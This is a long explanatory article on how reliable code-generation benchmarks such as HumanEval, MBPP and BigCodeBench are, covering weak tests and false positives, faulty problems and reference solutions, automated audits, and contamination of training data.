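In 2023, Liu and colleagues set out to find the false positives in HumanEval by generating about a thousand new inputs for each problem. Their method has four steps:

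1. **Seeds.** They show ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and ask for new inputs that would test the function harder. Three such prompts produce about 30 inputs per problem. A language model is useful here because some inputs need a particular structure, such as a palindrome, that random changes would rarely produce.
2. **Mutation.** ChatGPT is too slow and expensive to write every input, so a program takes an existing input at random and makes a small change that suits its data type. A number goes up or down by one. A string can lose, repeat or change a piece of itself. A list can lose, repeat, gain or change an item, and the same rules apply to whatever the item contains. Valid new inputs join the pool and can mutate again. This adds about 1,000 inputs per problem within an hour.
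3. **Contracts.** Some inputs make no sense for a given function, such as a negative length. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that every input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`, and the software discards inputs that break them.
4. **Comparison.** The software runs the reference solution on each input and requires the model's program to return the same output. This works only if the reference solution is right, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164, having found defects in more than 10% of the originals.

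HumanEval's problem 58 shows why the extra inputs matter. The function must return the unique elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program found the shared elements and sorted them, but its last line removed duplicates by turning the sorted list into a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in sorted order.

The program still passed HumanEval's tests. In one test the shared elements are 2, 3 and 4, which happened to come out of the set in the right order. Python keeps a small set in eight slots, puts each of these numbers in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order, so 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4. EvalPlus ran the program on two copies of `[6, 8, 1]`. Since 8 has a remainder of 0, it goes into slot 0, and the program returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

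### What the extra tests found

HumanEval+, the resulting benchmark, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval by the same count. Liu and colleagues ran both on 26 models. These are old models now, but the results are still the best-known evidence about HumanEval's tests. Here are four of them, with one greedy answer per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that were wrong |
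|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 (14%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 (6%) |

The paper reports relative reductions, so GPT-4's drop of 12.2 percentage points appears as about 13%. With one answer per problem, the relative reduction is the share of previously accepted programs that the new tests reject.

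Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues present this as a ranking that better tests corrected. The evidence for that is weak, because the new leads are only two problems and six problems, and Eval-Arena found no significant gap on HumanEval+ smaller than about 11. The reversal also disappears with random sampling. Phind-CodeLlama is then ahead of ChatGPT on both versions and WizardCoder-CodeLlama is behind on both. (Liu and colleagues sampled ChatGPT at only one temperature, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

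The drop in each model's score is much better established than the change in ranking, because both versions of the benchmark grade the same programs. A program that fails an extra test gives a different result from the corrected reference solution on that test's input. It is wrong only if the docstring specifies what should happen for that input, and docstrings don't always do so.

Running hundreds of tests takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well. A simple procedure repeatedly picks the test that adds the most, until the subset meets the same requirement as the full set. They tried three requirements. The first was to run the same branches of the reference solution (both outcomes of each `if`). The second was to catch the same artificial bugs, which software created by making small changes to the reference solution, such as turning `<`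 into `≤`. The third was to catch the same wrong programs from other models.

| Tests used | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same artificial bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Enough for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

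About six or seven well-chosen extra tests per problem therefore account for most of GPT-4's drop. Tests chosen to cover every branch, a common measure of thoroughness, account for very little of it. This may be because a test can run every line of a program and still miss a bug, as it would in ChatGPT's program for problem 58 if the test's numbers happened to come out in order.

The best single requirement for the smaller test set was that it catch other models' wrong programs. This works because models tend to fail on the same inputs, so the smaller set might accept wrong programs from a model that makes unusual mistakes.

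EvalPlus later applied the same approach to MBPP, adding an average of 104 tests to each problem in MBPP+, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Why the error can grow with k

Suppose a model never solves a problem, but 1% of its samples are wrong programs that pass the tests. Its true pass@k is zero for every k. The measured pass@1 is only 1%, but the measured pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

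The error doesn't always grow, though. If a model can solve the problem fairly often, it will almost certainly produce a correct program within 100 attempts, and the wrong ones no longer affect the result:

| Samples that are correct | Samples that are wrong but pass | Measured (true) pass@1 | Measured (true) pass@10 | Measured (true) pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0% (0%) | 9.6% (0%) | 63.4% (0%) |
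| 2% | 1% | 3.0% (2.0%) | 26.3% (18.3%) | 95.2% (86.7%) |
| 30% | 5% | 35.0% (30.0%) | 98.7% (97.2%) | 100% (100%) |

A large k is therefore most misleading for problems that a model can rarely or never solve, and weak models have more of those.

The results from Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. Across all their models, they report that the largest relative drop from HumanEval to HumanEval+ was 19.3% at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100. (The scores in their table imply a slightly larger maximum at k = 1, about 21%, for a small model called InCoder.) This looks like steady growth, but the three maximums needn't come from the same model. Individual models behave quite differently:

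| Model | Scores at k = 1 | Scores at k = 10 | Scores at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | 2.7 → 2.6 (down 4%) | 7.5 → 6.2 (down 17%) | 15.8 → 11.9 (down 25%) |
| StarCoder | 32.2 → 27.8 (down 14%) | 56.7 → 50.3 (down 11%) | 84.2 → 75.4 (down 10%) |
| ChatGPT | 69.4 → 62.5 (down 10%) | 88.6 → 82.1 (down 7%) | 94.0 → 91.1 (down 3%) |

As k increases, the drop grows on any measure for StableLM, the weakest of the three models, and shrinks for ChatGPT. StarCoder's drop doubles from 4.4 to 8.8 percentage points but shrinks as a share of its score.

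### A higher estimate from AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for programming competitions, gives a false-positive rate of 30% for HumanEval. The researchers took 50 problems that a model with one billion parameters had apparently solved, and read one accepted program for each. They did the same for APPS and for two versions of their own dataset, CodeContests:

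| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

The 30% is more than twice the rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model and had one attempt per problem. The AlphaCode model had 200 attempts, so the 50 problems probably included some that it "solved" only with a wrong program that happened to pass the tests. Each dataset's estimate also rests on 50 programs, which leaves a range of about 18% to 45% for HumanEval.

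APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval but twice the rate of false positives. The paper notes that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that several tests may check much the same thing. The model tested on APPS also had 50 times as many attempts, and APPS problems are harder, so the number of tests isn't the only thing that could affect the rate.

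To get from 62% to 4%, the researchers changed existing inputs at random and kept a new one only if 30 correct human-written programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests, or whose tests all expected the same answer, since a program that always printed "YES" could pass such tests.

Many of the remaining accepted programs were too slow for the competition's time limit, even if their answers were right. Counting these as failures too would raise the failure rate from 4% to 46%.

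### Repeated sampling with weak tests

Developers who generate programs until one passes the tests may stop at a false positive, a wrong program that the tests accept. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how well a weak model can perform with this method. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem from each model and 50 per MBPP problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran these on the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests.

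Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt. Extra attempts can't close that gap, because they produce more accepted programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

In fact, Stroebl and colleagues found that an accepted program is more likely to be wrong if it took many attempts to find. The reason is that the easy problems are soon out of the way. Their simple mathematical model shows how this happens, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

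- 58% of problems are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.
- The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

The model keeps trying each problem until the tests accept a program. These values give the following results for the first three attempts:

| Attempt | Hard problems, as a share of those still unsolved | Accepted programs that are wrong |
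|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

With unlimited attempts, the tests eventually accept a program for every problem, so the apparent score is 100%, but only 72% of the accepted programs are correct. The model gets 56% right on a single attempt, so repeated attempts help, but more computing power cannot raise the share of correct programs above 72%.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a right one. In experiments with real samples, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good. Five attempts or fewer were then best for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. The false-positive rate rose much more slowly with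 extra attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

Weak tests are concentrated in some of the problems, whereas in the mathematical model all problems have equally weak tests. More than 10% of accepted programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten false positives. One was for a HumanEval problem that asks for the positive numbers in a list. It turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list. A third gave the right answers but was too slow for large inputs, so it is wrong only if the task implies a time limit.

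*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) later found similar evidence when comparing methods for improving the quality of generated code. One method, "best-of-n", generates several programs and keeps the one that ranks highest. With this method, two of Google's Gemma models passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+ as they drew more samples. Weak tests may not be the main cause, because the ranking also favored programs with fewer warnings from code-checking software. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no method changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

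### What more tests can't fix

Adding tests has diminishing returns if the new ones resemble the old ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give a formula for this. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, and let ρ be the average correlation between tests, meaning how strongly they tend to catch the same programs. Then n tests are worth only about

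n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If p is 0.4 and ρ is 0.25, for example, 100 tests are worth about 3.9 independent tests, and no number of tests is worth more than 4. The share of wrong programs they catch therefore levels off at about 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

The formula is an approximation, but we should still expect a ceiling, because running the generator for longer won't catch a program that fails only on inputs the generator practically never produces. For example, changing numbers by one is unlikely to turn a ten-item list into one with a million items, so it won't expose a program that is too slow only on very long lists.

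Ma and colleagues tested this on competition problems, using wrong programs that people had submitted. On problems from the competition site AtCoder, 100 randomly generated tests caught 83% of the wrong programs. They caught all of the wrong programs for only 22% of the problems. On a smaller and more recent set of 270 problems, with about 41 wrong programs each, the researchers compared several ways of making 50 tests:

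| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems with every wrong program caught |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus's method | 71% | 15% |
| Random inputs from a language model | 81% | 17% |
| SAGA, the paper's own method | 91% | 33% |

SAGA prompts a language model with correct and incorrect programs written by people, and has it find inputs that distinguish them. This clearly helps, but SAGA's tests still accepted at least one wrong program on two thirds of the problems.

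These rates don't transfer directly to HumanEval+, because its problems are much simpler and it has about 15 times as many tests per problem. But the rates do show that a program can pass a large set of generated tests and still be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that any program passing the extended tests was correct. They point out that if some of those programs are wrong, the true false-positive rates are higher than the ones they report.

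New tests can also reject correct programs, as happened with the extra tests that cut false positives in CodeContests to 4%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these programs failed. Some problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Some generated inputs also break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description requires a positive number.

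EvalPlus's contracts are meant to prevent this, but they can't clarify an ambiguous docstring. In HumanEval's problem 149, some programs raise an error when the input list is empty, while the expected result is an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues note that many tasks don't specify how to handle such cases. Testing with an empty list then partly measures whether the model's program happens to match what the benchmark's writers intended.

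The benchmark's software can also introduce errors. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ problems because the extended tests rejected every model's programs that had passed the original tests. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. If they had kept these problems, they would have counted correct programs as false positives.

In principle, a mathematical proof could show that a program is correct for every possible input. Liu and colleagues call this the ideal. In 2023 they considered a general verifier for arbitrary problems out of reach, but they suggested adding formal verification to EvalPlus where possible. A proof would still need a precise statement of what the function should do, which docstrings often don't provide.

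### Can language models write the tests?

EvalPlus needs a language model only to generate test inputs, because the benchmark's reference solution provides the expected outputs. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference solution, so the model has to provide the expected outputs too.

Models are fairly good at producing a varied set of test inputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 recent Codeforces problems and, for each, 200 wrong programs written by people. With 20 inputs per problem, the best model exposed 95.7% of the wrong programs, close to the human experts' 97.2%.

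The gap was much larger when the model was given one wrong program and had to find a single input that broke it. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%. The human figures come from two strong competitors working on 20 problems, and Qwen3-32B is well behind today's models. The result still suggests that the high score on the first task came partly from having 20 tries.

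Expected outputs are harder to get right. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran generated tests on HumanEval's own code and found that many had wrong expected outputs. A model that writes tests from a faulty program may also mistake the program's behavior for the intended behavior. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes evidence that this happens.

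Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the two parts separately. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for problems from four benchmarks, including HumanEval+ and MBPP, some with deliberately unclear descriptions. The researchers kept programs that behaved differently from the reference solution and were hard to catch, taking at most one per model and problem. They then had language models write tests from the faulty programs:

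| Benchmark | Faulty programs for which a test input gave a wrong output | Faulty programs that a test actually rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 31.6% | 3.2% |
| MBPP | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.3% | 4.3% |

Most tests whose input made a program go wrong still accepted the program. A model writing a test this way for the ChatGPT program in problem 58 might have chosen `[6, 8, 1]` as the input and `[8, 1, 6]` as the expected answer.

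Detection rates would be higher for ordinary mistakes, since Hamidi and colleagues chose hard ones. They also hid the faulty program and had the model write the expected output from the task description alone. This raised the detection rate by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. They conclude that people still need to check the expected outputs.

Stronger models write better tests, at least in one specialized field. *QTestBench* (2026) had five models write tests for programs that run on quantum computers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 for accepting correct programs and at least 0.80 for catching bugs. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher for accepting correct programs (0.96) but lower for catching bugs. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder scored only 0.42 and 0.37 for accepting correct programs, because their tests were too strict and rejected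 much of the trusted reference code.

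## How often are the problems themselves faulty?

A correct program can fail because the benchmark is wrong. Estimates of the share of faulty problems range from a few percent to more than half, depending on the benchmark and on what counts as a fault. Many of the reported faults do not affect whether a program passes.

The description, the reference solution and the tests can each go wrong, with different effects on grading:

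| Fault | How a correct program can fail | How a wrong program can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The description is vague or wrong | The model chooses a reasonable reading that doesn't match the tests | The tests contain the same mistake |
| The reference solution is wrong | Someone used it to calculate the expected outputs | The program has the same bug |
| The tests require something the description doesn't mention | The program doesn't happen to do it | The program fits the tests but not the description |

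### Wrong reference solutions in HumanEval

While building HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to each of the 164 problems and compared its outputs with those of OpenAI's solution. They found defects in 18 of OpenAI's solutions, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on reasonably sized inputs. The logic errors are the most serious. Some of the edge-case failures may be matters of opinion, because docstrings often don't specify what to do with an empty input.

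In problem 124, the function has to decide whether a date such as `12-31-1999` is valid. OpenAI's solution returns `False` if this condition is true:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition is supposed to catch impossible days in the months that have 30. But Python applies `and` before `or`, much as arithmetic puts multiplication before addition, so the condition actually means:

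```python
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

For 31 December 1999, the part in brackets is false because 12 isn't in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function returns `False`, as it does for the 31st of every month. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix the condition, and a similar one for the months with 31 days needs the same fix.

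None of HumanEval's original tests exposes the bug, so correct programs pass, and OpenAI's faulty solution also passes, as a false positive. Correct programs would start to fail only if someone used the faulty solution to calculate the answers for new tests, because a test for 31 December would then require `False`. The share of HumanEval problems on which correct programs fail could therefore be much lower than the 11%.

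### Missing details in MBPP

There is better evidence that poor descriptions lower scores. When Austin and colleagues compared 100 MBPP problems before and after editing, two smaller models improved along with the largest one:

| Model size (parameters) | Originals solved | Edited versions solved | Solved only when edited | Solved only in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35 | 45 | 13 | 3 |
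| 68 billion | 48 | 61 | 16 | 3 |
| 137 billion | 63 | 79 | 16 | 0 |

(One table in the paper has its tick marks on the wrong rows, which makes the edited problems look harder. The text and the other figures agree that they were easier.)

Austin and colleagues then read the 38 problems on which a model had solved one version but not the other. Nine had no edits. Of the other 29, 15 had changes only to the description, seven only to the tests, and seven to both. Most of the new descriptions just added detail. For instance, one specified that a list had to be flattened before it was summed, and others specified what kind of value to return.

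Outright mistakes in the tests were rarer. Austin and colleagues mention correcting an error in one test. A few other tests wrongly required decimal numbers to match exactly. Some had to change because the function's expected inputs or outputs were unusual, such as a list written as a string.

### Tests that ask for something unstated

A few years later, stronger models were still failing MBPP problems for similar reasons. In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) attributed 18.82% of the errors made by models such as GPT-4 to faults in the problems: 10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. If the sample was 85 errors, which would fit these percentages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

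Here are some of the answers from GPT-4 that failed:

| Task | What the tests required | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Find lowercase sequences joined with an underscore | The text `'Found a match!'` or `'Not matched!'` | A function that returns the sequences |
| Find the list with minimum length | The length and the list | A function that returns only the list |
| Rearrange a string so that adjacent letters differ | A function named `rearange_string` | A function named `rearrange_string` |
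| Find the perimeter of a cylinder | 2 × (diameter + height) | π × diameter + 2 × height |
| Find the nth "smart number" | 30 when n is 1, with no definition given | n² |

In another task, the function must return the product of the "non-repeated elements" in an array. GPT-4 multiplied the numbers that occur exactly once, while the reference solution multiplies each distinct number once. Both give 6 on `[1, 1, 2, 3]`, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The results differ on a longer array in which 4 and 5 also repeat, where GPT-4's function gives 126 and the test requires 2,520. A small set of tests can miss an ambiguity like this, and adding a harder test then fails a program that is correct on one reading.

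Some of these failures probably depend on the prompt. GPT-4 usually got the function's name right but not the format of its result, which suggests that its prompt left out the assertions. MBPP's original prompt includes them, so a model can copy a required return value such as `'Found a match!'` from it.

The 18.82% is a share of errors, so it should rise as models improve. Suppose 16 of MBPP's 500 test problems are impossible to solve as written. A model that scores 80% fails 100 problems, so 16% of its failures are due to faulty problems. For a model that scores 95% and fails only 25, the share is 64%. Comparing two strong models on such a benchmark may mostly measure which one is better at guessing what the tests check for.

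Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, criticized MBPP's assertions for accepting only one form of input and output, even where the description allows several. For example, a natural way to convert a binary number in Python is `int(b, 2)`, which works if `b` is the text `"100"`. The MBPP test supplies the number `100` instead, so the program crashes. They also criticized the assertions for ignoring some instructions. A description may ask for a solution "using regex" (a notation for text patterns), but a program that does the job another way still passes.

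Their version, MBUPP, has clearer descriptions without such instructions, and several alternative sets of tests for many problems. One set might pass the binary number as text and another as a number, or the sets might put the inputs in a different order. A program has to pass every test in any one set. Uniyal and colleagues gave three OpenAI models only the description, with no signature or assertions, and counted a problem as solved if any of 25 samples passed:

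| Version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MBPP | 63.1% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| With clearer descriptions | 66.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| With alternative tests | 75.1% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| With both (MBUPP) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 88.2% |

Changing the tests helped much more than changing the descriptions. It also moved GPT-4 Turbo from about five points behind the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the original benchmark to slightly ahead on MBUPP.

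GPT-4o's 25-point gain overstates how much faulty problems affect scores in ordinary use, because most MBPP prompts show the assertions or at least a signature. MBUPP is also lenient by design. Some problems have as many as 16 alternative sets of tests, which gives a wrong program more chances to pass. Uniyal and colleagues found the alternatives by reviewing failed programs and deciding which should have passed, so the new tests may favor the models that wrote those programs.

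People can also disagree about whether a problem is faulty. Dai and colleagues consider the smart-number problem faulty because it leaves out the definition, but Uniyal and colleagues consider its description complete and attribute the failure to a gap in the model's knowledge of what a smart number is.

### Faults that don't affect grading

The largest manual review found something wrong with most prompts. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) read 3,566 Python and Java prompts sampled from nine benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP. Two of them independently examined every prompt, adding each new kind of issue to a shared list, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two reviewers' agreement score was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The work took about 650 hours.

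Only 659 prompts (18%) had no issues. But the ten types of issue differ greatly in how likely they are to change a program's result. The last column here is a judgment based on their descriptions:

| Issue | Prompts | Likely to affect grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted docstring | 1,835 | No |
| Function name doesn't match its purpose | 1,321 | Rarely |
| Ordinary comment instead of a docstring | 439 | No |
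| Inconsistent style | 311 | No |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 303 | Rarely |
| Unnecessary question in the prompt | 152 | No |
| Incomplete sentence | 132 | Possibly |
| Unclear description | 124 | Yes |
| Web address or reference | 18 | No |
| Wrong example | 15 | Yes |

Incomplete sentences, unclear descriptions and wrong examples account for 271 entries, so they affect at most 7.6% of the prompts. About 95% of the high figure in the second row comes from two datasets that give every function a meaningless name, such as `problem`.

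The figure is lower still for HumanEval. Siddiq and colleagues sampled 132 of its prompts and found unclear descriptions in two (1.5%) and wrong examples in two (1.5%). One of these faults is doubtful. The docstring for problem 12 shows the call `longest([])` followed by a blank line, where Siddiq and colleagues expected `None`. But a Python session prints nothing when a function returns `None`, so the blank line matches what a programmer would see.

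High scores also suggest that few HumanEval problems are impossible. If a model solves 98% of them, at most 2% can have tests that no reasonable program passes. This argument is weaker if the model learned the expected behaviour from published solutions, since it could then pass tests that nobody could predict from the docstring.

The review also provides some evidence that hand-editing helps. Siddiq and colleagues found no unclear descriptions in their sample of MBPP's hand-verified problems, but 6.3% of the prompts they sampled from a Python and Java version of nearly the full set had unclear descriptions.

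One experiment tested whether five models would do better on repaired HumanEval prompts, but the results are inconclusive. In Java, correcting the spelling in 22 prompts moved GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 90.0% to 88.3%, which is no real change. Renaming six badly named functions lowered its score on them from 87.5% to zero, and the other four models also scored zero, most likely because the tests still called the old names. In Python, GPT-3.5 scored only 24.9% even with the original prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured about 70% for ChatGPT, so something other than the wording was probably making its programs fail.

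### Automated audits

In 2026, researchers began using language models to check whole benchmarks for faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) audited BigCodeBench, whose tasks call library functions. The paper studied debates in which one model defends a program and another may criticize it, and a broken test could make the wrong side appear to win.

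They collected a debate on each of the 1,140 tasks. A language model then read the debate along with the description, tests and reference solution, and listed any faults. It flagged 646 tasks (57%), many of them for more than one reason:

| Issue | Times reported |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| A test crashes or checks for something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial programs | 243 |
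| The description contradicts itself or misstates the inputs or outputs | 72 |
| The description gives away part of the solution | 6 |

Of these 1,231 issues, 927 were major, meaning that they could change a verdict. The other 304 might only confuse a reader.

Task 120 is clearly faulty. Its description asks for a series as long as the number of days in a range, including the first and last dates, so 1 to 10 January should give a length of 10. The test subtracts one date from the other and requires 9, so it rejected careful programs from both sides of the debate. Other tests depend on things outside the task. One uses a web address that no longer works, and another rejects valid charts on Macs with newer versions of a plotting library, because those versions label positions with decimals instead of whole numbers.

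The 57% figure is much less certain than these examples. Most of the judgments came from one fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Elasky and colleagues used a stronger model to check only five debates. The verdicts matched in all five, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 57%. The audit rediscovered nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly, which is good evidence that it finds real faults but doesn't show how often it raises false alarms.

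People averaged 97% on BigCodeBench's tasks when its builders checked them. Such a high score would be unlikely if half of the tasks had a serious fault, unless people usually guess the intended reading. But the audit also missed some problems at first. A further review of the tasks that had passed led to changes in another 122, mostly because their tests were too weak. In total, Elasky and colleagues revised 768 tasks and excluded four.

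To check their revisions, they ran every new test on the reference solution and rejected any test that the solution failed. This prevents some bad repairs, but it can also reject a good test if the reference solution is wrong.

A broader audit gives a lower figure. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks. It reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 14.1% of them. They also tested the method, with an earlier Claude model, on three benchmarks for which others had compiled lists of known faults. The earlier model found 63% to 83% of the listed faults, but only 41% to 58% of its reports matched one. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real faults missing from the lists, so the method's true precision is probably higher.

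More realistic tasks do not necessarily have fewer faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark in which models change existing software projects, reports repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks (66%).

### What repairs do to the scores

Fixing a benchmark can leave the average score almost unchanged while altering many individual results. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, measured this on their own set of Python tasks, each with a description, signature, reference solution and tests. One of them, who hadn't written the tasks, checked each one for bugs in the solution, behaviour the description left out, and wrong programs the tests would accept. The reviewer had to reproduce every counterexample before recording it.

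The detailed record covers 138 draft tasks, of which 87 (63%) had at least one defect. The most common defect was weak tests, which the reviewer demonstrated in 59 tasks by showing a wrong program that passed. In 28 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention. In seven, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

Siddeeq and colleagues dropped three tasks and repaired the others. They then used both the old and new tests to grade 1,890 programs that seven models had written for 135 of the repaired tasks under two different prompts. The result changed for 170 programs, or 9%. Of these, 83 passed the old tests but failed the new ones, and 87 did the reverse. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of programs graded correct rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%.

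They did not cancel out for every model. Under the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. We would expect this if weak tests had been passing the worse models' mistakes while impossible tests had been failing the better models' correct programs, but we can't confirm it from the overall counts.

The models wrote these programs from the repaired descriptions, which favors the new tests. Some of the 87 programs that failed the old tests may have failed because they followed a detail missing from the original description. The comparison also can't show how many programs would have been wrong if the models had worked from the original, vaguer descriptions.

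## How much of HumanEval and MBPP has been found in training data?

Contamination means that benchmark problems or their solutions, exact or reworded, are in a model's training data. It can make scores misleading even when the problems have clear descriptions and thorough tests. Estimates for HumanEval and MBPP range from under 1% of the problems to 96%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers searched for and where, but models also differ greatly in how much of the benchmarks they can reproduce.

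### How problems get into training data

The simplest way for HumanEval to enter training data is through copies on public sites. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for every HumanEval prompt. They found each prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the matches were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset. A developer who collects code from GitHub will therefore collect HumanEval too, unless a filter removes it.

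Most filters look for identical runs of words, so they can miss a problem if a variable is renamed or a sentence is reworded. Looser filters can flag problems that aren't duplicates. For example, requests to check whether a string is a decimal number and whether it is a verb can differ by one word, but the programs have almost nothing in common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded duplicates of benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had worked hard to filter them out.

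Developers also train models on exercises written by other language models. If the model that writes the exercises has memorized HumanEval, some of them may be reworded HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with evol-instruct, a set of 110,000 synthetic prompts that developers have used to train models such as WizardCoder. HumanEval's `x_or_y` returns x if n is a prime number and y otherwise. The closest prompt in evol-instruct is a request for the same function in C++. Its wording is new and stilted, but it has the same function name and the example `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`, which a person or a model must have copied from HumanEval.

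Other resemblances could be coincidence. MBPP and evol-instruct both contain an exercise on finding the perimeter of a square, but so do many textbooks. Matton and colleagues point out that the number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any.

When a researcher tests a model over the internet, the company that runs it receives the benchmark's prompts and may also train on some of them later. Matton and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often it happens.

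Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by saving several versions and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and score about 90% on HumanEval, with one sample per problem. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between any two of them has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the best of the ten will score about 2.5 points too high on average, by luck. This selection puts no test content in the training data, so the searches described below can't detect it.

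### Searching for the same text

In 2021, MBPP's creators at Google compared the lines of each reference solution with their models' training data, excluding conversations and non-English documents. They ignored spaces at either end of a line and skipped lines that occurred more than twice in MBPP, since these were probably common ones such as `continue`. For each problem, they then found the document with the most matching lines. Only 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%) had more than half of their lines matched, and 91.5% had just one or two matching lines.

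Google hadn't published MBPP yet, so those matches are unlikely to be copies of it. They show how closely its problems resembled code that was already online. The 3.3% is therefore a baseline, and it doesn't measure overlap for models trained after MBPP came out.

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for copies of the benchmarks made after publication. Their dataset, also called The Stack, is a large public collection of source code downloaded from GitHub between November 2021 and June 2022. They searched its Python files for the exact text of the prompts. In the largest version, 338 files contained a HumanEval prompt and one contained an MBPP prompt, so HumanEval had spread to hundreds of files within a year of its release. MBPP's count may be much lower because its prompts are English sentences, which people may be more likely to keep in data files, whereas HumanEval's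 are Python code.

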